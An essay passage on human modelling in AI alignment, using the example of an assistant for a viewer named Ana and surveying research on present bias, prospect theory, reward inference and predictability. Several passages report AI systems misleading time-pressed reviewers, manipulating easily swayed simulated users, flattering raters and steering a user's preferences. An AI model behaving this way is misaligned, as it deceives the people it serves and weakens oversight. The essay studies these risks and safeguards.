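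This program had a model of humans, although it had learned that model entirely from other programs. Working well with someone seems to require some representation of what that person will do, but in a simple game the representation doesn't have to come from human data. It can also be very limited. What this program learned about its partners would not help it get a bad transit design past a reviewer.

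### Whether knowledge of people makes a system more manipulative

Kumar and Garrabrant believe that a system with an accurate human model is only a small change away from one that manipulates people. One commenter found this far-fetched and imagined a police department using a program to predict which crimes its detectives are likely to solve, so that they can spend their time well. Nobody, the commenter argued, would worry that this program was close to planning the perfect crime. The danger presumably depends on what information a system has about people and on how much using that information would advance the system's objective.

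Experiments from 2024 show how a system can gain from misleading people. In one set, researchers trained language models on the approval of people who had only a few minutes to check each answer. The models got better at winning approval but no better at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often. The same thing happened to the transit reviewers in the invented example. In another set, researchers trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, a few of whom were easy to manipulate. The chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate these users while behaving normally with everyone else.

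These results support the argument about audits, but they also suggest that knowledge of people alone does not cause the problem. The models had already learned a great deal about people from text, but they became more misleading when developers started to reward approval. Similarly, GPT-4o became more flattering in 2025 after an update that relied partly on users' ratings. An assistant that Ana rated at midnight might learn to tell her that one more episode won't hurt. If she rated it the next morning instead, it would be less likely to say so, even with the same knowledge of her weaknesses.

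Persuasion experiments test more directly what personal knowledge adds. If it were the main source of a system's influence, giving a language model information about the person it was talking to should make it much more persuasive. Experiments since 2025 have had mixed results. In one, a model that debated people online was more persuasive when it was given basic facts about them, such as their age and politics. But in much larger experiments on political questions, personal details made little difference. Training a model to persuade had a far larger effect, as did instructing it to fill its answers with facts and evidence. The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate.

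Keeping Ana's age and politics from her assistant would therefore protect her privacy but probably leave most of its persuasive power intact. However, these experiments mostly gave the models a few facts and a short conversation, whereas an assistant may have years of records. It could know that Ana gives in more easily when her husband is away, which is much more useful to a manipulator than her age. The experiments provide little evidence about the effects of such intimate knowledge, which should worry supporters of this view more than any other kind.

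### Systems that change the preferences they serve

A system can also influence what people want without telling them anything false. Russell's assistance game, in its basic form, assumes that a person's reward function stays the same while the machine learns about it. But a person's tastes depend partly on what they watch, and an assistant that recommends what to watch can therefore change the preferences it is trying to learn.

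Suppose she now enjoys well-made dramas and doesn't much like serials that end every episode on a cliffhanger. If the assistant recommended only those serials for a month, she would come to love them and lose interest in the dramas. The table shows how much a month of each would be worth to her.

| What she watches | With her present tastes | With the tastes she would acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Dramas | 5 | 2 |
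| Cliffhanger serials | 1 | 9 |

An assistant might try to maximise Ana's enjoyment over time, measured each month by the tastes she has in that month. If it leaves her alone, she gets 5 every month. If it changes her tastes, she gets 1 in the first month and 9 in every later one. Both plans total 10 after two months, but after three months she gets 19 if it changes her tastes and 15 if it leaves her alone. The assistant would therefore try to change her tastes, even though it understood her perfectly and cared only about her preferences.

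Judging every plan by Ana's present tastes would rule this out, but it would also make the assistant refuse to help if she asked to learn to enjoy opera. The two cases differ in whether she would endorse the change. Her enjoyment before and after does not settle that, because the numbers could be exactly the same for opera as for the serials. Researchers who compared several such rules in 2024 found that each one either permitted influence that people would object to or made the system too cautious to be much use.

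An assistant without a human model could not plan to change Ana's tastes, but it could still change them by accident. If it repeated whatever had led to her longest sessions, it would probably drift towards cliffhangers. To notice the effect on her, someone would have to estimate what she would have watched and enjoyed if the assistant had left her alone. That estimate requires a human model, so accidental influence is harder to detect without one.

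### What remains of the view now that leading systems learn from human text

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI system trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. The Overcooked programs were trained in a virtual world, but the leading AI companies used human text and video, so it is too late for general-purpose assistants to avoid human models. Kumar and Garrabrant thought human modelling was worth doing either very well or not at all, so they expected that developers would have to choose early.

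Developers can still build specialised systems that model people as little as possible. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for instance, does not need a model of what its users find convincing.

Developers of general systems can still keep the audit independent, even though the system is not. A proof checker accepts or rejects a mathematical proof by fixed rules, so knowing about mathematicians won't help a system get a false proof accepted. People still have to make sure that the system proved the theorem they had in mind. The transit developers could simulate a week of journeys and count how many passengers miss their last bus. Ana could compare how much she sleeps with and without the assistant, which would be harder to distort than her opinion of it. Each of these checks measures a result instead of approval, but somebody who understands people has to choose the right result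 to measure.

Safeguards that don't depend on a human model are also valuable because they are less likely to fail at the same time as the model. If three safeguards each have a 60% chance of stopping an accident, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If all three rely on the same human model and fail together, the chance is 60%. A limit on what Ana's assistant can spend or delete, and an off switch that it cannot disable, would still work if the assistant completely misunderstood her.

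## Models of human error from cognitive science and behavioural economics, and the cost of a wrong one

Spending limits and off switches reduce the harm an assistant can do when it misunderstands someone, but they don't help it understand that person. Designers can turn to researchers who study human decisions for help with this. Ho and Griffiths, who are cognitive scientists, write that engineers often ask them for the latest model of human behaviour that they can plug straight into a control system, and that they have to reply that no such model exists.

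An engineer needs a theory that predicts accurately and applies to situations nobody has studied. The theory that people maximise expected utility applies everywhere, but since the 1970s psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented many ways it is false. They produced a long list of mistakes that people make in specific situations, but it is hard to know which will matter in a new one. Several formal models try to keep the theory's generality by changing only part of it, such as how people value losses, how they treat the future, what they believe or how much they think.

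### Prospect theory

Under expected utility theory, a gamble is worth

Σ p·u(x)

to a person, where p is the probability of each outcome x and u(x) is how much she values it. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory replaces this with

Σ π(p)·v(x)

Here v values each outcome as a gain or a loss, usually giving losses more weight (loss aversion). π adjusts the probabilities, typically giving small ones too much weight.

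Suppose someone offers Ana a coin toss in which she wins $110 or loses $100. On average she would gain $5. If losses count double for her and she treats the probabilities correctly, the toss is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −45 to her, so she refuses.

Modelling loss aversion helps a system to tell a dislike of losing from a dislike of the thing on offer. Ana might keep refusing a cheaper electricity tariff that occasionally produces a high bill. A system using a noisily rational model could infer that she likes her present supplier. If its model included loss aversion, it could attribute her refusals to the occasional high bill and predict that she would accept the same tariff with a cap on bills.

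The main evidence comes from choices between gambles, such as the thousands that Peterson and colleagues collected, which no other published theory predicted better.

Loss aversion is less clearly an error. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model it as a function applied to each reward, and point out that a loss-averse person then behaves exactly like a rational person with different rewards. An observer therefore can't tell from her choices whether she exaggerates losses or really minds them more. Ana's caution serves her well if she would brood for weeks over losing $100, but costs her money if she would forget the loss by the next day.

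### Present bias and the value of Ana's episodes

Present bias is easier to recognise as an error, because it makes people abandon their own plans. Economists often write it as

value of an option = what it brings now + b × everything it brings later

where b is 1 for someone without the bias and lower for someone who has it. Another version, hyperbolic discounting, multiplies an outcome d days away by 1/(1 + k·d), so that its value falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

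The classic evidence is a reversal of preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind, as Ana does between six o'clock and midnight.

Suppose an episode gives Ana 6 units of enjoyment tonight but takes away 10 tomorrow, leaving her 4 worse off. Her b is 0.5, and she chooses with some random error (β = 1).

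| When Ana chooses | What the episode seems worth | How often she chooses to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1 | 73% |
| The day before | 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2 | 12% |
| If she had no present bias | 6 − 10 = −4 | 2% |

Suppose an assistant observes only her late-night choices and assumes noisy rationality with β = 1. She watches on 73% of nights, so the assistant infers that the next episode is worth ln(0.73/0.27), or about +1, to her. Its true value to her is −4, so the assistant has both the sign and the size wrong. If it acts on this estimate by starting the next episode automatically every night, her average loss rises from 2.9 to 4 a night.

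Longer observation makes matters worse, because the assistant becomes very sure of the wrong answer. After 30 nights, its estimate would typically lie between about 0.2 and 1.8, and after 1,000 nights between about 0.9 and 1.1. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly proves that when demonstrators are slightly mistaken about what a task is for, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias. By contrast, a system that is wrong only about how randomly someone chooses gets her rewards wrong by a constant factor but still gets their signs right.

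Observing choices that Ana makes in advance helps much more. Suppose that for some nights the assistant also lets her decide a day ahead, and she chooses to watch only 12% of the time. A noisily rational model has to fit both sets of choices with one value. If there are equally many of each, that value is about −0.3, which implies that she hardly cares whether she watches. A model with present bias can account for the difference. In that model, the choices made in advance imply that b times the episode's net value is −2. Since b can't be more than 1, the net value must be −2 or lower, so the assistant can tell that the episode harms her without knowing how strong her bias is.

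To work out the size of the harm, the system needs one more fact, such as the benefit she gets from the episode. If that benefit is 6, her late-night choices imply that b times the harm is 5. Her advance choices then imply that 6b − 5 = −2, so b is 0.5 and the harm is 10.

The assistant can also make the opposite mistake. Ana's husband watches on 73% of nights too, but he has no present bias. He gains 6 from an episode and loses 5 the next day. If the assistant assumed that b was 0.5 for everyone, it would estimate his next-day loss at 10 and try to talk him out of watching, even though watching leaves him better off. It could correct this error by looking at his choices in advance, because he would choose to watch just as often the day before.

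### Inferring beliefs and desires together

People also act against their aims because they are misinformed. Suppose Ana wants to be asleep by midnight and starts an episode at 11.30, thinking it lasts 25 minutes, but it is a double-length finale. An assistant that knows the running time and assumes she does too will conclude that she doesn't mind staying up.

Bayesian theory of mind avoids this by inferring beliefs and desires jointly:

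P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The first term on the right is the probability that she would act as she did if she had those beliefs and desires. Modellers usually assume that she acts sensibly on her beliefs, whether or not they are true.

Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that Ana wants to be asleep by midnight. At 11.30, people who want that will start an episode 80% of the time if they think it is short and 10% of the time if they think it is long, while people who don't mind will start either 80% of the time. Ana then starts a long finale. If the assistant assumes that she knows how long it is, the probability that she wants an early night falls to 11%. If it allows an 80% chance that she thinks the finale is short, the probability falls only to 45%.

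Ho and Griffiths review experiments in which adults, children and infants interpret other people in roughly this way, allowing for what the other person can see and how much effort an action takes. Bayesian theory of mind is therefore a good candidate for some of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought people must have. But these experiments test how people explain one another's behaviour, not how they make their own decisions.

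In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) extended the approach to mistaken beliefs about how the world works. They simulated an animal that looked for food in two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and coloured lights gave an unreliable hint of whether it was there. The animal was wrong about all the rates. For example, it assumed that food appeared in the first box, if empty, with a probability of 0.2 at each step, when the true figure was 0.15. From the animal's movements and the colours it had seen, the method recovered both its false assumptions and how much effort it was willing to make. This shows that a system can sometimes separate mistaken beliefs from willingness to make an effort, though the simulated animal made its choices exactly as the method assumed.

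In an essay on wrong human models, Steinhardt and Evans imagine a system that infers someone's goals from what she types. She keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them. If the system's model of her allows for false beliefs but not for forgetting, it might conclude that she likes resetting passwords.

### Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's restaurant experiments

Evans and colleagues combined false beliefs with present bias in a single model. They imagined people walking through a small town to find lunch. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in when she gets close to it. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Alice is "naive", meaning that she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, whereas Beth is "sophisticated" and foresees that she would.

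Their system considers many possible people who differ in their preferences, beliefs, strength of discounting, foresight and amount of random error. It simulates how each one would plan the walk, then uses Bayes' rule to give more probability to those who would have taken the observed route.

From Alice's walk, the system infers that she either chooses very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the doughnuts, because she set off towards it, but not very strongly, because she gave in. The system can therefore use a single walk to infer which option someone prefers and to put an upper limit on how strong that preference is.

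Beth's detour has another possible explanation if a noodle shop on her route is closed. She may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. The system includes both this explanation and the one that she was avoiding temptation.

In a third case, a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The system gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that did not model present bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the detour as random.

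Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks. The 120 people who knew that the walker was well informed and usually preferred the café rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. A smaller group without that background more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference, as the system did. In the third case, 54% of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café.

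That last figure is weak evidence because its seven-point margin of error includes an even split. It still counts against the idea that people simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one. The experiments also use human judgement as the standard, so they show that a system can reproduce some of the assumptions people make about one another, but not that those assumptions are right. Evans and colleagues call for other standards.

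### Resource rationality

Many apparent errors make sense once one counts the cost of thinking. Resource rationality is the theory that people make good use of limited time, attention and memory:

value of a way of deciding = value of the decisions it leads to − cost of the thinking

Suppose Ana's television offers forty programmes. She would find one worth 6 to her if she considered them all, and one worth 5 if she considered only the first three. Each programme she considers takes 0.1 off that value. She is right to stop after three, because that leaves her with 5 − 0.3 = 4.7, whereas considering all forty would leave her with 6 − 4 = 2.

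The theory can explain why people have particular biases, and so when to expect them. Ho and Griffiths give the example of people who concentrate on extreme outcomes when they judge a risk. This distorts their estimates but makes them less erratic when people can imagine only a few outcomes. In an eye-tracking study, people choosing between three snacks looked longer at the ones they valued more, which is sensible if each glance improves their estimate of a snack's value and only the best candidates matter.

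In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) used this theory to infer what drivers overlook. They assume that a driver plans with a simplified picture of the road that includes only some of the objects on it. The value of a picture is how well the driver does by planning with it, minus one point for each object it includes. A driver who wants to overtake will therefore usually think about the car ahead and the car in the passing lane, but not about a car parked on the verge. Habit also affects what drivers notice, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may ignore ice that a driver from North Dakota would look out for.

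On one simulated road, a driver lost 100 points for hitting a parked car, and two patches of ice made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. A fully attentive driver avoided both patches, while one with a strong habit of ignoring ice drove over them and risked hitting the parked cars. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the driver took everything into account, so it has to attribute the second driver's route to her preferences and might infer that she doesn't much mind crashing.

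Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to recover the habits from their driving. A habit of ignoring traffic cones was easier to recover than one of ignoring parked cars. Parked cars matter so much that drivers usually attend to them despite the habit, so the habit leaves little trace in the data. Some of the most dangerous habits are therefore the hardest to detect. A later test used real road scenes, but the drivers were still simulated.

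### Options that people never considered

When Ana looks at three programmes out of forty, an assistant may assume that she rejected the other thirty-seven. This is a form of misspecification, a mismatch between how a system assumes people choose and how they really do. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in bright packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

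The mistake enters through the bottom line of the noisily rational formula:

P(she chooses c) = exp(β·U(c)) / Σ exp(β·U(c′))

The sum covers every option c′ she could have chosen. If the system includes the wrong options, it draws the wrong conclusion from her choice even when β is correct.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across small maps with patches of lava, and varied which routes the person and the robot took into account. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost by using the wrong set of routes, and found that it depended heavily on how the robot's set differed from the person's.

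| Best route | How the two sets differed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both considered it | Each set had routes that the other lacked | −0.001 |
| Only the robot considered it | The robot's set included all of the person's routes | 0.228 |
| Only the robot considered it | Each set had routes that the other lacked | 2.059 |

In the last row, the robot could infer the opposite of the person's real preference. Suppose Ana notices only two programmes, both violent, and picks the less violent one. The other violent programme is missing from the assistant's list, and the assistant assumes she was choosing from a page of comedies. Her choice is the most violent programme on that list, so the assistant infers that she likes violence.

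Such reversals were rare. The median regret was zero, and one of the 24 trials accounted for about half of the total in the last row. But a system used by millions of people will still encounter many rare cases. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards overestimating how many options people considered. This is usually safer than underestimating, because it tends to make a system less confident than it should be.

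People also turn down options that they notice but can't easily judge. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study assistants that suggest changes for a user to accept or reject. A programmer might reject a sweeping improvement to her code because checking it would take all day. In their model,

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ·(ΔV − ρ·g(d))))

where ΔV is how much better the proposal would be for the user, d is how far it departs from what she has now, and g(d) is how hard such a change is to evaluate. The number ρ says how much that difficulty puts her off, and κ says how decisively she responds, much as β does.

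Suppose that κ is 1, ρ is 0.5 and g(d) is d². The assistant proposes that Ana start her series half an hour earlier, a change of size 1 that would benefit her by 2. She accepts with a probability of 82%. It also proposes a complete new evening routine, a change of size 4 that would benefit her by 6. She accepts this with a probability of only 12%. An assistant that ignored the difficulty of judging the routine would infer that she expected it to leave her 2 units worse off.

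Zhu and colleagues tested their assistant on 200 simulated users, each of whom wanted to reach one of four goals through a series of accepted proposals. When proposals were hard to evaluate, an assistant that always made the most valuable proposal never succeeded. One that allowed for the difficulty, but planned only for the next response, succeeded 21.5% of the time. Their own assistant also took into account what each response would reveal about the user, and succeeded 51.5% of the time. It had no advantage when proposals were easy to evaluate.

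They also prove that, in this model, a user will probably reject the proposals that reveal most about how much effort she will spend. An assistant that only sought Ana's agreement would therefore learn less about her. The simulated users followed the assistant's own formula exactly, so the experiment shows the benefit of a correct model but doesn't test whether this one is correct.

### When a wrong model is worse than none

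Chan and colleagues compared the effects of many biases by changing one equation. A rational person values a situation s according to

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·(r + γ·V(s′))

She takes the action with the best combination of immediate reward r and the value of the situation s′ that follows, where γ sets how much the future counts. Changing the equation in different ways models different kinds of people. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives noisy rationality. Distorting the probabilities gives optimism or an illusion of control, distorting r gives loss aversion, and lowering γ gives short-sightedness.

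They then simulated these people in small artificial environments and tried to infer their rewards. They scored each inference by its log loss, −ln(the probability given to the true reward function), where lower is better. A system that wrongly assumed a biased person was noisily rational could score worse than one that ignored her behaviour altogether.

Ana's case shows how this can happen. Suppose she prefers the sleep to the episode. An assistant that starts with even odds on her preference has a log loss of 0.69. After watching her for ten nights, it puts the odds at 400 to 1 in favour of the episode, and its log loss rises to 6.0.

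In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a woman has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. By the sixth day, a noisily rational model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does it, the model explains all her choices as random, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

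Testing a model's predictions may not reveal the problem. Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that gets her goal right but makes a few small errors about how she pursues it could easily do worse.

A system doesn't need to know a bias exactly. Chan and colleagues found that a system that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often inferred rewards much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming none. Ana's case is similar. Suppose the assistant knows that an episode gives her 6 but guesses that b is 0.7 when it is really 0.5. It would infer from her late-night choices alone that the episode's net value is −1.1,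 which understates the loss but still leads to the right advice. Only a guess above 0.83 would give the wrong sign. A guess of 0.3 would give −10.7, which might make the assistant much too insistent.

### How known errors can reveal what people want

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person's preferences can be easier to infer than a rational person's, provided the system has a correct model of the bias. In one test, a simulated driver had to join a lane of traffic, and the system had to infer which of four reward functions she had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way with all four, so the system learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The system learned about as much from her behaviour as it would from the answer to one yes-or-no question.

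Ana's lapses could be informative in the same way. If she had perfect self-control, she would go to bed at midnight whatever was on, and the assistant would never learn which series she liked best. Because she sometimes gives in, the assistant can notice which series keep her up.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a related result for people who decide with incomplete information. It is easier to identify how they weigh two kinds of mistake when the decisions they face are more uncertain. The assistant learns very little if Ana takes an umbrella when rain is certain, but if she takes one when the chance of rain is 20%, it learns that she minds getting wet much more than carrying an umbrella.

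Chan and colleagues found that, in their random environments, loss aversion was the only type of bias that never made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality. They also warn that a system needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it, but an approximate model is often enough to avoid the worst mistakes.

All the people in the experiments were simulated because of a problem that affects the whole field. To check whether a system has correctly inferred a real person's rewards, researchers would already have to know those rewards. They could learn them only from the person's behaviour or statements, using the same kind of assumptions they wanted to test.

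### Whether small errors stay small

Nobody will ever have a perfect human model, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct answers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it may not when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any set of observed choices, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the system's model predicts, but whose rewards the system gets badly wrong.

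Suppose the assistant sees Ana set the bedroom heating to 20.3 degrees and infers that she likes a fairly warm room. Suppose also that people who love the cold are oddly drawn to exactly 20.3 degrees, but otherwise choose as the assistant's model predicts. The model is wrong only about a tiny range of temperatures, so it is almost right about everyone. But Ana's one observed choice is in that range, and someone who knew about this quirk would take it as strong evidence that she loves the cold.

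People are unlikely to have odd habits at precisely the points where a system happens to observe them. Hong and colleagues therefore add an assumption, called log-concavity, which roughly means that as a reward grows, people's choices shift smoothly in one direction. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate better never makes her switch to vanilla. They can then prove that

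expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. The error in the human model is a standard measure of how far its predicted choices differ from the person's real ones. Halving it also halves the limit on the error in the rewards, so work on better human models should pay off.

The guarantee is less useful as a safety margin. Hong and colleagues derive a further limit for a system that misjudges how short-sighted someone is:

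error in the human model ≤ 2·A·R·|γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

A is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true weights on future rewards. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and weights of 0.99 and 0.9, the limit is 360, which is far too high to rule out a serious mistake. The log-concavity assumption can also fail, as Hong and colleagues found in a simple navigation problem.

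The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more reassuring. Ten people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the system had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A system that assumed expert flying would presumably place the pad too close to where they came down. As the researchers moved the system's model from expert flying towards an imitation of the players, its estimate steadily improved. The players were real people, but the researchers could check the estimate because they had set the players' goal, and nobody has set Ana's goal.

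Hong and colleagues' result is compatible with Chan and colleagues' warning, because modelling someone with a strong and consistent bias as noisily rational is a large error in the human model.

### How well laboratory biases carry over to other settings

Much of the evidence for these models comes from gambles, small payments and simulated people. Some biases do seem to run in the same direction in everyday life. For example, the viewers Bao studied watched more short dramas on a commercial app than they had intended.

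The measured size of a bias may not carry over from one task to another. A researcher might estimate b by offering Ana a choice between money today and more money next week. But she doesn't have to spend the money on the day she gets it, whereas she enjoys an episode as she watches it. Her b for payments could therefore be close to 1 while her b for television was 0.5, and an assistant that used the payment figure for television would get the sign wrong. Results may not transfer even when the task stays the same, as Thomas and colleagues found when they tested a network trained on online gambles against choices made in a laboratory.

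Economists use their models to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried, so the models must hold under new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The researchers inferred what car buyers wanted by assuming that they choose rationally, and calculated that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on fuel would benefit most Danes. A model that only described past purchases could not have predicted this, since the tax had hardly varied. But the conclusion depends on the assumption that buyers are rational. If they think too little about future fuel bills when they choose a car, the same purchases imply different preferences, and the reform might help them less.

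Biases can also change as people gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on imperfect people assumes they always behave in the same way. It studies people who are still finding out what they like. If Ana has just started watching a new kind of series, her first few choices may be experiments. An assistant that took them as evidence of settled tastes could keep offering her things she has already decided against.

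One response is to learn each person's rules in the setting where the system will use them. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) did this for people who judged which of two patients should receive a kidney. Psychology supplies only the general form of the model, in which a person simplifies each fact about the patients, for instance by ignoring it or noting only whether it passes a threshold, then adds up the results and compares the totals. The data determine which simplifications the model attributes to each person.

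For example, one participant cared a great deal about whether a patient had any dependents, but hardly about how many. The years of life a transplant would add mattered to this participant only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, captured neither rule. No general list of biases would have predicted them either, and other participants had different rules.

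The model was barely more accurate than logistic regression. In two studies with 15 and 40 participants, it predicted 90% of choices in each, while logistic regression predicted 90% and 89%. The choices alone are therefore weak evidence that people think the way the model describes. Better evidence comes from simulated participants, whose rules the model recovered, and from earlier interviews in which people described similar rules.

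Cousins and colleagues suggest that accurate prediction may be enough for a recommender system, and that faithful models matter more in fields like medicine, where people need to check the reasoning. Ana's assistant recommends television, but a rule she can read could still be useful. If the assistant told her that she nearly always plays another episode when one ends before 11.45 and her husband is away, she could say whether that was a lapse or how she likes to spend those evenings.

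## How far human behaviour can be predicted at all

A rule that describes what Ana nearly always does will still be wrong on some nights. A better human model might predict those nights correctly, or they might be unpredictable for any model with the same information. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that if the best existing method is already close to the limit of what can be predicted, engineers will gain little from a better algorithm, even when accuracy is low.

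### Irreducible error and learning error

Suppose that Ana watches another episode on 70% of nights, and that each evening the assistant states a probability that she will. Its error is the squared difference between that probability and what she does, counting watching as 1 and stopping as 0. If it knows nothing about the particular evening, it can do no better than to say 0.7 every time. Its average error is then

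0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Suppose a person does a particular thing on 70% of evenings, and an assistant has no information about which evenings those will be. Its best prediction is a probability of 0.7 every evening, which gives an average squared error of 0.21. This is the irreducible error, which remains even when the assistant makes the best possible use of the available information. An assistant that has seen too few evenings and predicts a probability of 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.22. The extra 0.01 is learning error, which will shrink as the assistant sees more evenings.

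Irreducible error can fall when the predictor has more information. Suppose Ana's husband is away on half of all nights, and she watches on 90% of those nights and 50% of the others. An assistant that can see his calendar can predict 0.9 for the nights he is away and 0.5 for the rest. This lowers its average squared error from 0.21 to 0.17, which no algorithm could achieve without the calendar.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, used the same decomposition to investigate why children's lives are so hard to predict:

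expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

The children belonged to the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed thousands of families in large American cities since around 2000. Other researchers had tried to predict the children's average school grades at 15, on a scale from 1 to 4, from data collected up to age 9. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the most accurate algorithm had predicted. The main interviewer did not know which children these were.

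Some of the irreducible error came from events that happened after the data used for prediction were collected. Bella had a happy early childhood, but then her father died, and she eventually dropped out of high school. Charles went to an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. For one term he worked in the basement, where he often played video games instead. The algorithm had predicted a grade average of 3.15, but he reported 1.75. His mother then stopped him from working in the basement, and his grades recovered.

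In other cases the survey could have recorded the relevant fact but didn't. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour looked after Lola before school, and her grandparents provided an address that got her into a better school. She averaged 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. Survey answers can also be too coarse for the algorithm to distinguish between children who ticked the same box. At nine, Hennessey described herself as "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. She later told the interviewers that her mother ignored her when she needed help, fought with her and sometimes threw her out. She averaged 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71.

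Learning error was probably large too. The survey supplied 12,942 facts about each child. Even if every fact were a yes or a no, the possible combinations would outnumber the atoms in the universe. No two children match, so an algorithm has to estimate what is typical for a child from others who are only roughly similar. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 facts and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the algorithm would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 children.

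Collecting more data therefore doesn't necessarily reduce both kinds of error. Data on more children would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More facts about each child would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the algorithm would have more to estimate. Ana's assistant has the same problem. It could record what she ate, who phoned her and how her day went, but it would have only 365 evenings a year from which to learn what those facts predict.

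The interviews are better evidence that these sources of error exist than of how much each contributes. People can usually find an explanation for a bad year at school once they know it happened. Charles's case is more convincing than most because his grades recovered when the supposed cause went away. Lundberg and colleagues also looked for a few missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, but they found none, and what mattered differed from family to family.

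### Noise ceilings and completeness

When many people respond to the same items, researchers can use the differences between their responses to estimate the best accuracy any model could reach on that set of responses, called the noise ceiling. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), participants ranked the similarity of the same faces differently, so a model that made one prediction for everybody could not agree with all of them. The researchers compared each person's ranking with the average ranking of the whole group, which gave an upper estimate of the ceiling because the average included that person's own answers. Leaving those answers out gave a lower estimate.

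If a model has to predict an average rating, the ceiling depends on how many people contributed to it. When two people's ratings have a correlation of r, the average of n people's ratings has a reliability of

n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

and a perfect model would have a correlation with that average equal to the square root of the reliability. If r is 0.4, the ceiling is 0.63 with one rater, 0.92 with eight and 0.95 with fourteen. A model that scores 0.6 is therefore almost perfect if one person rated each item, but has a lot left to learn if fourteen did. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a reliability of 0.90 would have taken about 14 raters per item when they saw the items out of context, and 25 to 29 when they saw them in context.

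*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) finds that common methods set the noise ceiling too low for recordings of brain activity, so a model can appear to have reached the limit when it could still improve. A ceiling estimated from a group of people also counts every difference between them as noise. Someone who knew the individuals could predict some of those differences, so the group's ceiling does not limit how well an assistant could predict a particular person's behaviour.

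Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned the idea into a score for theories:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

A theory that does no better than a naive guess scores 0%, and one that captures everything predictable from the available information scores 100%. In their main example, 179 students in Zurich stated how much each of 50 gambles was worth to them. The naive guess was the gamble's average payoff, and its mean squared error was 103.81. Prospect theory reduced the error to 67.38. To estimate the irreducible error, the researchers predicted each gamble's value from the average answer that other responses gave for that same gamble, and got 65.58. Prospect theory's completeness was therefore

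(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 95%

They applied the measure to two other tasks. In one, people chose among three actions in a game they had not played before. In the other, people wrote down eight coin flips that were supposed to look random, and the goal was to predict the last flip from the first seven. The errors are in different units, so only the last column is comparable across tasks.

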